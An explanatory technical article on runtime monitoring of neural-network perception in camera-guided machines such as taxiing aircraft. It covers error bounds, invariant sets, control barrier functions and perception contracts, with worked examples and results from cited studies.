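# Runtime monitors on neural perception feeding verified controllers

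## How perception, controller, proof and monitor fit together

A runtime monitor on neural perception is a safety component for machines that steer by camera. A neural network estimates the machine's position from each image, and a conventional control program, the controller, acts on that estimate. Engineers can often prove that the controller keeps the machine out of danger as long as the error in the estimate stays within a stated bound. They cannot prove that the error stays within that bound for every image a camera might take outdoors, so they add a monitor that raises an alarm during operation when the error appears to exceed it. A simpler controller, the fallback, then takes over.

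Runtime monitoring applies to aircraft, cars, trains and drones. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, explains that the measures engineers take before operation, such as preventing and removing faults, are often not enough to certify a system that relies on machine learning to read its sensors, which is why part of the safety work is done during operation.

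### The loop on the runway

A common test problem is an aircraft that must taxi down a runway without leaving it. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, study it in a flight simulator, with a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan rolling at 5 metres per second and a camera on its right wing. Two numbers describe the aircraft's situation: its offset p from the centreline, in metres, and its heading error θ, the angle between its nose and the direction of the runway. A neural network estimates both from the image. The controller is one line of arithmetic that sets the steering angle φ:

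φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The further the aircraft has strayed to the right, the harder it steers left, though it steers less sharply if its nose already points left. In a time step of length Δt, the aircraft shifts sideways by vΔt sin θ and turns by (v/L)Δt tan φ, where v is its speed and L is the distance between its front and back wheels, 5 metres.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write systems of this kind as a single equation:

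x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(x(t), e)))

The formula reads from the inside out. The state at time step t is x(t), here the pair (p, θ). The environment, e, is anything that changes the image without moving the aircraft, such as light, rain, fog or worn markings. Perception, h, is the camera and the network together, and it turns the state and the environment into an estimate. The controller, g, turns the estimate into a command. The dynamics, f, are the laws of motion, which turn the current state and the command into the next state, x(t+1). The cycle then starts again, which is why the system is called a "closed loop".

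An engineer can write f and g on a postcard. With h that is hopeless. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, divide it into a sensing step and a perception step and treat both as black boxes. The same position on the runway can produce any number of different images, depending on the light and the weather. (The equation, incidentally, lets e act on the estimate alone. Rain that also made the tarmac slippery would have to enter f as well.)

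Perception error is the difference between the state the network reports and the true state. Suppose the aircraft is 3 metres right of the centreline and points straight ahead. If the network reports this correctly, the controller computes φ = −0.74 × 3 = −2.22, a turn to the left. If rain on the lens makes the network report 3 metres *left*, the controller computes +2.22 and the aircraft turns towards the edge, even though the controller is working as designed. A small error does far less harm. If the reported offset is always 1.3 metres too large and the heading is right, the aircraft settles parallel to the centreline, 1.3 metres to one side.

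Whether 1.3 metres matters depends on the limit for p, which varies between studies. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) puts the runway edges 10 metres from the centreline. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses a limit of 8 metres for an experimental Boeing taxiing system.

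### What the network computes

A neural network is a long chain of small calculations called neurons. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes the basic design, in which each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. One such function, ReLU, keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. For example, if a ReLU neuron has weights 0.5 and −1, inputs of 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so its activation is 0.3. Inputs of 0.2 and 0.5 give 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so its activation is zero and the neuron is inactive.

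A layer is a group of neurons that all take their inputs from the previous layer. The first layer receives the pixels, and the last outputs the estimate. During training, a program adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the recorded true positions for a collection of images. The weights do not change after training.

Boeing's network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that its estimate of the offset is wrong by 1.185 metres on average over 11,108 test images. That average is of little use in a proof, which needs the largest possible error, and a finite set of test images does not reveal it.

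### What it means to verify a controller

Verifying a controller means proving that nothing bad happens from any starting position, while testing it means running it from only some of them. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual verification procedure. An engineer supplies a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check, all in mathematical form. A program then checks whether the system satisfies the property and typically gives a counterexample if it doesn't.

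For the aircraft, the property is that the offset never exceeds the limit. Being inside the limit now does not guarantee this. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall yet but certainly will. Proofs therefore use an invariant set, a set of safe states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. The engineer picks a candidate set R inside the limit and shows that from every state in R, the next state is also in R. Proving this for one step is enough, because the same argument then applies to the next state.

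With a perfect h, this is ordinary control engineering. An imperfect h requires the stronger condition that the next state lies in R for every estimate within the error bound of the true state. A perception contract generalises this bound by specifying, for each true state, the set of outputs the controller can tolerate.

Either way, the result has the form "if the assumptions hold, the system is safe". As *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) explains, a proof establishes a property of a model, and that property carries over to the physical machine only if the assumptions are true. Their survey of 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance collected 423 assumptions and found that those about sensing and perception were often underspecified. This is a problem because the assumption about perception is the one most likely to fail in a camera-guided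 machine.

### Why the network's task has no formula

Verifying h as well would be the obvious remedy, but to check that h reports the centreline correctly, a program needs a formula such as "for every image that shows a runway, the output is within 1.3 metres of the true offset". Two parts of that sentence have no mathematical definition.

A formal specification of the perception network would have to define both "image that shows a runway" and "true offset". Katz and colleagues shrink their images to 8 by 16 grey pixels, but with 256 shades of grey there are still 256¹²⁸ possible images, a number with 309 digits, and nearly all of them are noise. They point out that specifying which ones count would require defining every pixel image that looks like a runway. "True offset" raises a further problem, which Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues describe in *CAMUS* (2019) for pedestrians in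 front of a car. A rule that extracted the pedestrians' number and positions from the pixels without error would already solve the problem the network is trained to solve, so it could replace the network.

Girard-Satabin and colleagues contrast perception with a neural network for aircraft collision avoidance, for which researchers did prove safety properties. An engineer could write that network's requirement as inequalities because its inputs were meaningful quantities, such as the position of the other aircraft, whereas a single pixel has no such meaning. The size of a perception network is a separate difficulty.

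One partial workaround is to replace the camera with a generative model, a second network that produces an image for a given state, and verify the resulting loop. This method is improving quickly. On an automatic emergency braking benchmark with grey images, Akinwande and colleagues settled all 10,000 regions of the starting conditions, where the best earlier method had left 38% undecided. However, the guarantee covers only images that the generative model can produce, and no formal result connects those to the real camera.

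Another way is to restrict the scene. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) prove an error bound for a network that locates a camera relative to a flat object of known shape, such as a traffic sign or a runway marking. The bound holds only if the object is fully visible and the image differs from the ideal one by no more than a fixed amount of pixel noise. A dirty lens or a half-buried marking can violate either condition.

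Seshia and colleagues proposed writing the exact specification for the whole machine, where a requirement such as "keep a minimum distance from other objects" is easy to state. They still want a specification to test the network against, but it could be approximate. The designers then work out which assumptions about the environment are enough for the whole machine to meet its requirement, and choose assumptions that the machine can check while it runs.

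### A chain of four claims

Runtime assurance combines monitoring with a switch and a fallback. Its best-known rescue did not involve neural networks. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the automatic ground-collision system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The unverifiable component in that case was the pilot. With neural perception it is h, which makes the monitor's job harder. The general scheme of Hobbs and colleagues gives the safety mechanism the true state as an input, but on the runway the true state is unavailable.

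For a camera-guided aircraft the safety argument consists of four claims:

1. Bounded error: the loop is safe as long as the perception error stays within the stated bound.
2. Detection: the monitor raises an alarm whenever the error leaves the bound.
3. Timing: after an alarm, the switch hands over control soon enough for the fallback to work.
4. Fallback: the fallback controller keeps the aircraft safe from every state in which it may take over.

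The bounded-error claim covers the aircraft while the error is within the bound. If the error is outside the bound, there has to be an alarm, then a timely handover, then a fallback that works. If any one of the claims is missing, the argument doesn't cover every situation.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, built a complete system for a simulated taxiing aircraft that must stay within 6 metres of the centreline. Their bound allows estimation errors of up to 1.3 metres in offset and 7 degrees in heading. The fallback brakes to a stop and needs only the speed, which comes from sensors other than the camera. They trained the network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings. In 20 runs without a fallback, rain began after 20 seconds, the estimates degraded at once, and the aircraft ran off the runway every time. Their safety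 theorem for the complete design explicitly assumes that the error stays within the bound until the alarm.

The other claims fail less dramatically. On timing, an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second, 5 metres from the centreline and with its nose 10 degrees outward, drifts sideways at 5 × sin 10°, or 0.87 metres per second, and reaches the 6-metre limit in 1.15 seconds. In the benchmark of Katz and colleagues, as Akinwande and colleagues specify it, the steering changes only once a second, so a monitor that needs two bad images before it raises an alarm would act too late. On the fallback, Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone whose emergency plan is to land, even though there may be a busy road below. They make the normal controller plan ahead so that a safe landing place is always within reach.

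The size of the error bound links the claims. A large bound makes the normal controller cautious because it has to allow for larger errors, while a small one sends the aircraft to the fallback more often. Engineers can prove the bounded-error and fallback claims from f and the two controllers, which they know, but the evidence for detection is statistical because it depends on how h behaves on real images. Sinha and colleagues set their alarm threshold from recorded runs, so their guarantee weakens if conditions in service differ from those in the recordings.

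### Alarms and operating conditions

A monitor can miss an alarm by staying silent when the perception assumption fails, or raise a false alarm when the assumption holds. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, write that "false alarms are safe, but missed alarms are not." This presupposes a safe fallback and leaves out how false alarms interrupt the task. A monitor that always raised an alarm would never miss a failure, but it would also keep the aircraft from reaching the end of the taxiway.

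Many monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs, which differ by some stated measure from those the network was trained on. For example, an image of rain is out-of-distribution for a network trained only on images of clear mornings. Cheng and colleagues note that machine learning defines the concept ambiguously. It also differs from a perception error, because the network may classify an unusual image correctly or an ordinary one incorrectly. Ruchkin and colleagues ask how far an out-of-distribution image of a stop sign invalidates a proof that a car will not collide, and say the answer is unclear.

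The operational design domain is the stated range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. It determines which values of e in the loop equation the safety claim has to cover. If the domain is "daylight, no rain", the designer doesn't have to account for rain, but somebody must keep the aircraft parked when it rains. In practice the boundary is seldom this clear. According to Cheng and colleagues, the domain is often defined only implicitly, by the images the developers happened to collect. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, add that many automated systems work in surroundings that change over the years and that nobody can specify completely.

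Some of the gaps can be found only through analysis. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) examined a vision-based landing system and a drone flying through gates. Their method identified conditions that could make such systems unsafe, including a sun low on the horizon. A domain described as "daylight, no rain" would not have excluded that condition.

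## Proving a controller safe when perception error is bounded

With the aircraft's motion reduced to a single number, the proof of the bounded-error claim takes only a few lines. Let y(t) be the offset from the centreline at time step t, in metres, positive to the right. The network reports y(t) + e(t), where e(t) now stands for the perception error and not for the environment. The controller moves the aircraft back by a fraction k of the reported offset, while wind and uneven ground push it sideways by d(t):

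y(t+1) = y(t) − k(y(t) + e(t)) + d(t)

The proof assumes that the error is never larger than ε and the push never larger than δ, in either direction. Within those limits the errors may be random or constant, or an adversary may choose them. Collecting the terms in y gives

y(t+1) = (1 − k)y(t) − k·e(t) + d(t)

For k between 0 and 1, the worst case is that all three terms push the same way, so

|y(t+1)| ≤ (1 − k)|y(t)| + kε + δ

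If the aircraft is within R metres of the centreline, its next offset is at most (1 − k)R + kε + δ, which is no larger than R as long as R is at least ε + δ/k. The interval |y| ≤ ε + δ/k is therefore an invariant set.

With k = 0.2, δ = 0.1 m and ε = 1 m, the aircraft stays within 1 + 0.1/0.2 = 1.5 m. No smaller bound is guaranteed. If the aircraft is 1.5 m to the right and the network reports 0.5 m, the controller moves it 0.1 m to the left, and a 0.1 m push to the right returns it to 1.5 m. If the limit is 3 m, the largest error bound the controller can tolerate is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 m.

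The bound on e has to hold only for images taken inside the invariant set. It need not hold for images taken from the grass, because the aircraft never goes there. The one-step proof uses the bound only for the current image, and the bound applies there because the aircraft is inside the set when the image is taken, so the argument is not circular.

### The same controller with a 4-metre error

Suppose the network now reports every position 4 m too far to the right. The aircraft starts on the centreline and nothing pushes it. The controller steers left, and the offset after t steps is −4(1 − 0.8ᵗ):

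| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True offset (m) | −0.80 | −1.44 | −1.95 | −2.36 | −2.69 | −2.95 | −3.16 |
| Reported offset (m) | 3.20 | 2.56 | 2.05 | 1.64 | 1.31 | 1.05 | 0.84 |

At step 7 the aircraft is past the 3 m limit, although the run looks fine from the reported offset alone. The controller is unchanged and the proof is still correct, but the proof assumed an error of at most 2.5 m.

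The alarm and handover must happen in the steps before the aircraft passes the limit. A more aggressive controller leaves fewer steps. With k = 0.5, the guaranteed interval improves from 1.5 m to 1.2 m, but the 4 m error now takes the aircraft past the limit at step 3.

*Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case on real hardware, involving a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers by laser rangefinder. Researchers had verified the car's controllers in a simulated environment, but it had several accidents on a real track, where laser beams bounced off metallic surfaces and left gaps in the measured surroundings. Covering the reflective surfaces significantly reduced the number of accidents.

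### From an interval to a set of states

A real taxiing aircraft has at least two state variables, offset and heading, and a limited steering angle. No short formula gives the invariant set, so a program has to compute it or find another way to show that the aircraft stays on the runway.

One method is to compute reachable sets. A program starts with all the states the aircraft might be in and applies the dynamics with every permitted error and disturbance. It encloses the results in a slightly oversized shape and repeats the calculation from there. If no shape touches the runway edge, no permitted run reaches it within the computed steps. Waite and colleagues verify their systems this way, but with a noise model learned from data instead of a fixed ε, so their proof covers the disturbances that model can produce.

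*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) shows how such proofs work. It replaces the camera and network with a simpler function that returns a set of possible outputs, and proves the control loop safe with that function in place. The real loop is then also safe if the outputs of the real camera and network always fall in that set. The paper gives only statistical evidence that they do.

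Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from the accident to find every state from which some combination of errors and disturbances, within their assumed bounds, could force the aircraft off the runway. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) apply it to the taxiing controller of Katz and colleagues in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They choose error bounds that cover a given share of the errors on test images, and recompute the dangerous states as that share rises. At 99.7% coverage, 3 images in 1,000 still fall outside the bound, which at one image per second is one every five and a half minutes on average.

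Lin and colleagues also vary the two steering gains. A controller that reacts strongly to offset over-corrects when the network's position estimate is wrong, and drives the aircraft off the runway. In the one-variable example, the gain k had no such effect, because ε entered the result in full for any k. On the runway, a steering mistake also turns the aircraft, so it keeps drifting after the mistake ends.

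A program can also use the result of a Hamilton-Jacobi calculation during operation, as a safety filter. The filter lets the controller's command through if it is safe for every state the aircraft might be in, and otherwise substitutes a safer one. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, built such a filter for a taxiing aircraft under attack by someone who alters the camera image slightly. Their theorem assumes a known error bound for unaltered images, which they would establish by calibration after training, and a known limit on how much the attacker can change each pixel. From these the filter computes a box of possible states around each estimate. If the aircraft starts in the safe set, it stays there, under two further conditions:

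- Near the edge of the safe set, a single steering direction must be right for all the states in question. Engineers can check this in advance.
- The box must be small enough for that to apply. This has to be checked while the aircraft is moving.

In simulation, the attack steered an unfiltered aircraft off the runway, while the filtered one stayed on. At one point the box of possible positions extended past the runway's edge, but full right rudder was the correct response for every position in the box. The filter took about 0.03 seconds per step. The computation required beforehand grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the method suits small models.

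### Staying close to the training images

All of this takes ε as given. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) derives it from the network's behaviour around its training data, for machines with known linear dynamics. The paper assumes that the error is at most R₀ at every training position and changes by at most S per metre within a distance r of that position. The error at a distance a ≤ r from a training position is then at most R₀ + S·a.

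That helps only if the machine stays close to its training positions, and how close it stays depends in turn on the error. Let D be the largest distance it would stray with perfect perception, and let Φ be the number of metres of extra straying that each metre of error can cause. The distance is then at most D + Φ times the largest error. Putting one inequality into the other gives

largest error ≤ (S·D + R₀) / (1 − S·Φ)

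as long as S·Φ is below 1 and the resulting distance is no more than r. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the S in front of D, but the two inequalities behind it require one.) The theorem thus needs accurate perception only in a neighbourhood of the training data, and proves that the machine never leaves that neighbourhood.

In the runway example, the bounds depend heavily on S. Suppose all the training images come from the centreline, so D is δ/k = 0.5 m and Φ is 1. With R₀ = 0.3 m and S = 0.2, the error is at most (0.1 + 0.3)/0.8 = 0.5 m and the aircraft stays within 1 m of the centreline. With S = 0.8, the error bound rises to 3.5 m and the offset bound to 4 m, beyond the 3 m limit, although the network is equally accurate on its training images. At S = 1 there is no bound. For example, a network that outputs "on the centreline" for every image has S = 1. It has no error on the centreline,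 but its error grows by one metre for every metre the aircraft strays, so the controller never corrects the offset. Dean and colleagues prove that for one class of systems this limit on S·Φ is necessary as well as sufficient.

Their basic model also assumes that position alone determines the image, so it leaves out rain and low sun, although they expect the results to extend to some kinds of image noise. S has to be measured. They sample densely around each training point, take the steepest change in error they find, and add a margin for what lies between the samples. The size of that margin depends on a further assumption about how smooth the error is.

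In a driving simulator, with a network trained on about 30,000 images, controllers designed this way stayed near the training data. Standard controllers drifted away from it until perception and control failed together.

### Barrier functions with a margin for error

A control barrier function B(x) can show that a controller is safe without computing whole sets of future states. B is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The controller may choose only commands that keep B from falling faster than a set rate, which in the simplest case is α·B for a positive constant α. This limit shrinks as B does, so B never drops below zero.

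Take a robot rolling towards a wall s metres away, with B = s. Its speed v must satisfy v ≤ αs. If α is 0.5 per second, the robot may do 2 m/s at a distance of 4 m. If it has only an estimate ŝ that may be wrong by ε, the rule becomes

v ≤ α(ŝ − ε)

With an error bound of ε = 1 m, the permitted speed at an estimated distance of 4 m drops to 1.5 m/s. The robot stops when the estimated distance is 1 m, at which point the wall is between 0 and 2 m away.

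Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, generalise this margin. For an estimate x̂ and a command u, they require

Ḃ(x̂, u) + α(B(x̂)) ≥ ε·(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖)

Here Ḃ is the rate at which B changes, and α may be any suitable increasing function. The constants L₁, L₂ and L₃ limit how quickly the terms on the left can vary with the state. The right side is therefore the most that a perception error of size ε could inflate the left side. The size of the command, ‖u‖, appears because an error may also distort its effect, which makes large commands riskier. For the robot and the wall, L₁ and L₃ are zero and L₂ is α, which gives the speed rule above.

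The theorem requires the error to be at most ε for every measurement the sensor can return from anywhere in the safe set, though ε may differ between measurements. The safe set is a larger region than the neighbourhood of the training data in the 2019 theorem. The newer theorem also assumes that each state produces exactly one measurement and that the state can be determined from that measurement.

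If ε is too large, no command satisfies the inequality. Programmers often add a slack term, which lets the software violate the inequality at a high penalty so that it always returns a command. Dean, Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the relaxed controller does not necessarily enforce safety.

With a constant error of 0.2 in the measured pitch angle, a simulated Segway left the safe set under an ordinary barrier filter but stayed inside it under the robust one. In a second test, the pitch estimate came from camera images, and the robust filter, with ε set to 0.2, again kept the Segway in the safe set. The largest estimation error in that run was 0.201, so the theorem did not strictly cover it.

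Later work relaxes some of these requirements. In *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) construct a filter without knowing ε. Their theorem has two error thresholds. While the error stays below the lower threshold, the original safe set is invariant. Between the two, the theorem guarantees only that a larger set is invariant, and that set includes states the designer wanted to exclude. An engineer therefore still needs an error bound to know which guarantee applies. For machines with actuator limits, *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves that the true state is safe if the estimate stays inside a suitably reduced set, and that a safe controller exists throughout that set.

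### What a larger error bound costs

In the runway example, each extra metre of ε removes a metre of usable tarmac on each side. In other systems, the effect of increasing ε is less regular. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) simulated a drone flying past an obstacle of 0.25 m radius, with 1,000 starting states for each filter and each error size. A run timed out if the drone stayed safe but failed to reach its goal.

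| Filter | Unsafe runs, ε = 0.1 | Unsafe runs, ε = 0.3 | Timed out, ε = 0.1 / 0.3 | Time to goal, ε = 0.1 / 0.3 | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0% / 0% | 4.50 s / 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| Filter of Nanayakkara and colleagues, strong setting | 0% | 3.8% | 0% / 0% | 4.54 s / 4.54 s | 0.59 ms |
| One command safe for every possible state | 0% | 0% | 3.0% / 2.0% | 4.59 s / 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
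| Worst case for drift only | 0% | 0% | 0% / 0% | 4.53 s / 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0% / 0% | 4.50 s / 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

Tripling ε adds less than a tenth of a second to any of the successful flights. The more serious problem is that some drones never arrive. When the obstacle is straight ahead and the position is uncertain, the drone should pass on the left in some of its possible states and on the right in others, so a filter that must choose one command for all of them may not get the drone around the obstacle. The last two filters in the table, which are the paper's own, avoid this by giving up part of the guarantee. After the drift-only filter chooses a command, a check shows whether the proof covers that step. The learned margin has no formal guarantee, though it kept a robot dog safe in all ten hardware trials, compared with seven out of ten for an ordinary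 barrier function.

Too large a margin can also leave a machine moving but failing to do its task. Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a robot that had to follow a winding path in a corridor. When the margin was large and the actual error was small, the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor and did not try to follow the path.

*ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) increases the margin only when the network appears uncertain, to avoid using a large ε all the time. Yun and Azizan trained a simulated car's perception on small round obstacles and then tested it on large squares, triangles and stars. With an ordinary barrier filter, the car had no collisions with the round obstacles but hit the new ones in 18% of runs. With either version of the adaptive filter, it had no collisions. The version that measures uncertainty by the disagreement between several networks left the car stuck in 66.3%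 of runs. The other left it stuck in only 3.9%, but its margin contained the true distance to the obstacle only about a fifth of the time, so a valid error bound cannot explain its lack of collisions. Yun and Azizan describe their safety assurance as empirical.

A margin can also vary with the state. In a one-dimensional test by Rober, Rose and How, measurements were far more sensitive to noise near one boundary than near the other. The filter of Nanayakkara and colleagues used the maximum error everywhere, so it kept the system equally far from both boundaries. GUARDIAN used error bounds computed for each measurement and kept the system away only from the boundary where the measurements were poor.

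## Perception contracts and how they are built

A perception contract replaces the single error bound with a set of permitted outputs, M(x), for each true state x. Miao and colleagues define a contract by two conditions, for an invariant set R and a chosen set of environments E′:

- Conformance: h(x, e) lies in M(x) for every state x in R and every environment e in E′.
- Correctness: f(x, g(z)) lies in R for every state x in R and every output z in M(x).

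As in the loop equation, e stands for the environment. If both conditions hold, a machine that starts in R stays there, because conformance ensures that the network's output lies in M(x), and correctness ensures that every output in M(x) leads to a next state in R.

The correctness condition does not involve the camera or the network, so an engineer can prove it from the equations of motion and the controller's code. Conformance depends on both the camera and the network, and engineers can only test it on samples. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody has a formal description of which images belong to which true state.

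In a useful contract, M(x) is large enough to contain the network's outputs and small enough that the controller is safe for every value in it. Either condition is easy to meet alone. If M(x) contains every conceivable output, any network conforms, but the controller cannot be safe for all of them. If M(x) contains only the exact true value, a sound controller is safe, but no real network conforms.

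### Why the permitted error depends on the position

Take the one-variable runway example again, with k = 0.2, pushes of up to 0.1 m and a 3 m limit. If the true offset is y and the network reports z, the next offset is y − 0.2z plus the push, so the aircraft stays within the limit whenever

|y − 0.2z| + 0.1 ≤ 3

This holds for every z from 5y − 14.5 to 5y + 14.5, and that interval is the largest correct contract:

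| True offset (m) | Permitted reports (m) | Permitted error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −14.5 to 14.5 | −14.5 to +14.5 |
| 1 | −9.5 to 19.5 | −10.5 to +18.5 |
| 2 | −4.5 to 24.5 | −6.5 to +22.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 29.5 | −2.5 to +26.5 |

A uniform bound has to work in the worst row, which gives the 2.5 m found earlier. On the centreline the controller can tolerate nearly six times as much. The direction of the error also matters. An aircraft 3 m to the right comes to no harm if the network exaggerates its offset, because it then steers harder towards the centre. (The figures are so generous because the requirement only forbids leaving the 3 m strip, and says nothing about swerving inside it.)

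Suppose a network can be wrong by up to 4 m when the aircraft is within 2 m of the centreline, but by at most 2 m when it is farther away. A proof with a uniform bound has to use 4 m everywhere, and the smallest interval it can guarantee is 4.5 m, which is too wide. The contract's error limit is at least 6.5 m in the inner zone and at least 2.5 m in the outer one. The network's errors are within both limits, so the aircraft provably stays within 3 m of the centreline.

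### Building the sets from the safety requirement

Hsieh and colleagues built contracts of this kind for a simulated electric car that keeps to a four-metre lane. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in the camera image, and conventional software turns them into an offset from the lane centre and a heading error. The construction has four steps:

1. Divide the states into cells, covering offsets up to 1.2 m and headings up to 15 degrees, and collect at least 300 images in each. The roads had two, four or six lanes, in daylight or at dawn.
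2. In each cell, fit a linear formula that predicts the network's output from the true values. Its prediction is the centre of the permitted set, and it includes any steady bias the network has in that cell.
3. Search for the output closest to the centre that would break the invariant from some state in the cell. The radius of the set is just under that distance.
4. Put the resulting sets in place of the network and check the controller's code and the equations of motion with CBMC, a tool that verifies C programs.

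Each set therefore gets its position from the data and its size from the safety requirement. The sets meet that requirement by construction, but how often the network's outputs fall inside them has to be measured. With 160 cells, the finest division in the study, over 90% of outputs fell inside the set in several cells. Coarser divisions did worse, partly because one straight line fits the network's behaviour less well over a large cell, and partly because the worst state in a cell determines the radius for all the others. Testing only on two-lane roads raised the percentages, since the network's outputs varied less.

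The scores were very low in a band of cells running through the lane centre because of the invariant. Hsieh and colleagues had required that a measure combining offset and heading error never increase, a common way to prove that a controller is stable. The equivalent in the runway example is requiring that the offset never grow. Without any push, that permits only outputs between 0 and 10y. At 10 cm from the centreline, the network's output may be anything from 0 to 1 m, but on the centreline it must be exactly zero. No network achieves that, so every network fails the requirement on the centreline, where the aircraft is in no danger.

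To check this explanation, Hsieh and colleagues repeated the construction with other measures of error. When the measure counted only the offset, the low scores fell along the line where the offset is zero. When it combined offset and heading in the usual way, they were confined to a small area around the origin. A contract for a farm robot that steers between rows of corn or tobacco showed much the same pattern, although its network and dynamics were different. A low score can therefore result from an overly strict requirement as well as from a poor network.

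A high score is also not a probability of safety. Hsieh and colleagues sampled their test images evenly over the states and environments, and they warn that this sampling has no connection to the mix of conditions a car would meet on the road.

### Learning the sets as decision trees

Balls around a fitted line describe the permitted set only crudely. Astorga and colleagues, working with the same car and farm robot, instead express the contract as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the true and reported values. A learning program and a solver take turns building it. The learning program first fits a tree that accepts every case in the image data where the network's error did no harm. The solver, Gurobi, then looks for a pair of true and reported values that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant. If it finds one, the learning program adds the pair as a forbidden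 case and fits a new tree. The process ends when the solver finds no such pair.

The resulting rules are readable, but hardly anyone would think of them. The first test in one tree is whether the true offset, true heading, reported offset and reported heading add up to at least 0.163.

Astorga and colleagues dealt with the problem at the lane centre by relaxing the invariant to let the combined error grow, as long as it does not exceed a threshold ρ. In the runway example with ρ = 1 m, an aircraft on the centreline can tolerate any report between −5 m and 5 m, whereas the report previously had to be exact. In the car study, raising ρ from 0 to 1 removed the failing regions around the lane centre.

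The failures in the remaining regions were real. When the car was far from the centre and pointed outwards, the network often failed and the controller drove off the road. For such regions, Astorga and colleagues built contracts that include only the harmless training images. Those contracts may well be correct, but the excluded training images already show that the network does not conform to them.

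The correctness proof has a small gap because rounding and approximated trigonometric functions sometimes caused Gurobi to return counterexamples that the tree had excluded. When Gurobi returned only these false counterexamples, Astorga and colleagues accepted the contract as safe, though they acknowledge that they had not strictly proved it safe.

Their safety theorem also assumes that the model of the vehicle and its surroundings covers everything the real ones can do, including any skidding.

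A contract makes road tests more informative if other instruments measure the car's true position. A car may stay in its lane on a dry road despite a perception error that would be dangerous at a higher speed or on a wet surface. Checking each output against the contract exposes that error, because the contract must hold for every speed and surface in the model. In ordinary operation the true position is unknown, so the system has to work backwards from an output to the states that could have produced it. Miao and colleagues used this approach to keep a simulated car safe in 33 of 45 scenarios that had previously ended in a safety violation.

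### Fitting the network first and narrowing the conditions

The landing study by Li and colleagues reverses the procedure. It first fits the sets to the network's actual errors, so that they contain a chosen share of its outputs, and then checks whether the controller is safe with sets of that size. If it isn't, the algorithm narrows the range of conditions and repeats the process.

The simulated aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point at a height of 120 metres and descends at 3 degrees. A network locates known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a sequence of shrinking boxes or abandon the approach. The ambient light varies in strength from 0.2 to 1.2 on the simulator's scale, and the angle of the sun relative to the runway also varies.

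Li and colleagues asked for a true conformance rate of at least 90%. To be 99.9% sure that a measured rate is no more than one percentage point too high, they needed

ln(1000) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 34,500 samples

The algorithm takes 40,000 samples and fits the centre of each set by regression. It then chooses a radius, which varies with the state, so that at least 91% of the samples lie inside. A second program uses this contract to compute all the states the aircraft could reach. If some of these states lie outside the boxes, the algorithm splits the set of starting positions and discards lighting conditions in which the estimates are far from the truth. If all of them lie outside at some moment, it reports a counterexample.

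After 12 rounds it found a contract with a measured conformance rate of 92.4%, for which the reachable states stayed inside the boxes. The discarded conditions did not form a simple range:

- Much of the region with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15 was too dark or too bright for reliable estimates.
- At nearly normal ambient light, between 0.95 and 1.1, the algorithm removed sun angles of about 14 to 23 degrees, because glare hid the runway points.
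- At the same sun angles but with dimmer ambient light, between 0.4 and 0.6, the system was reliable, since the sun made up for the missing light.

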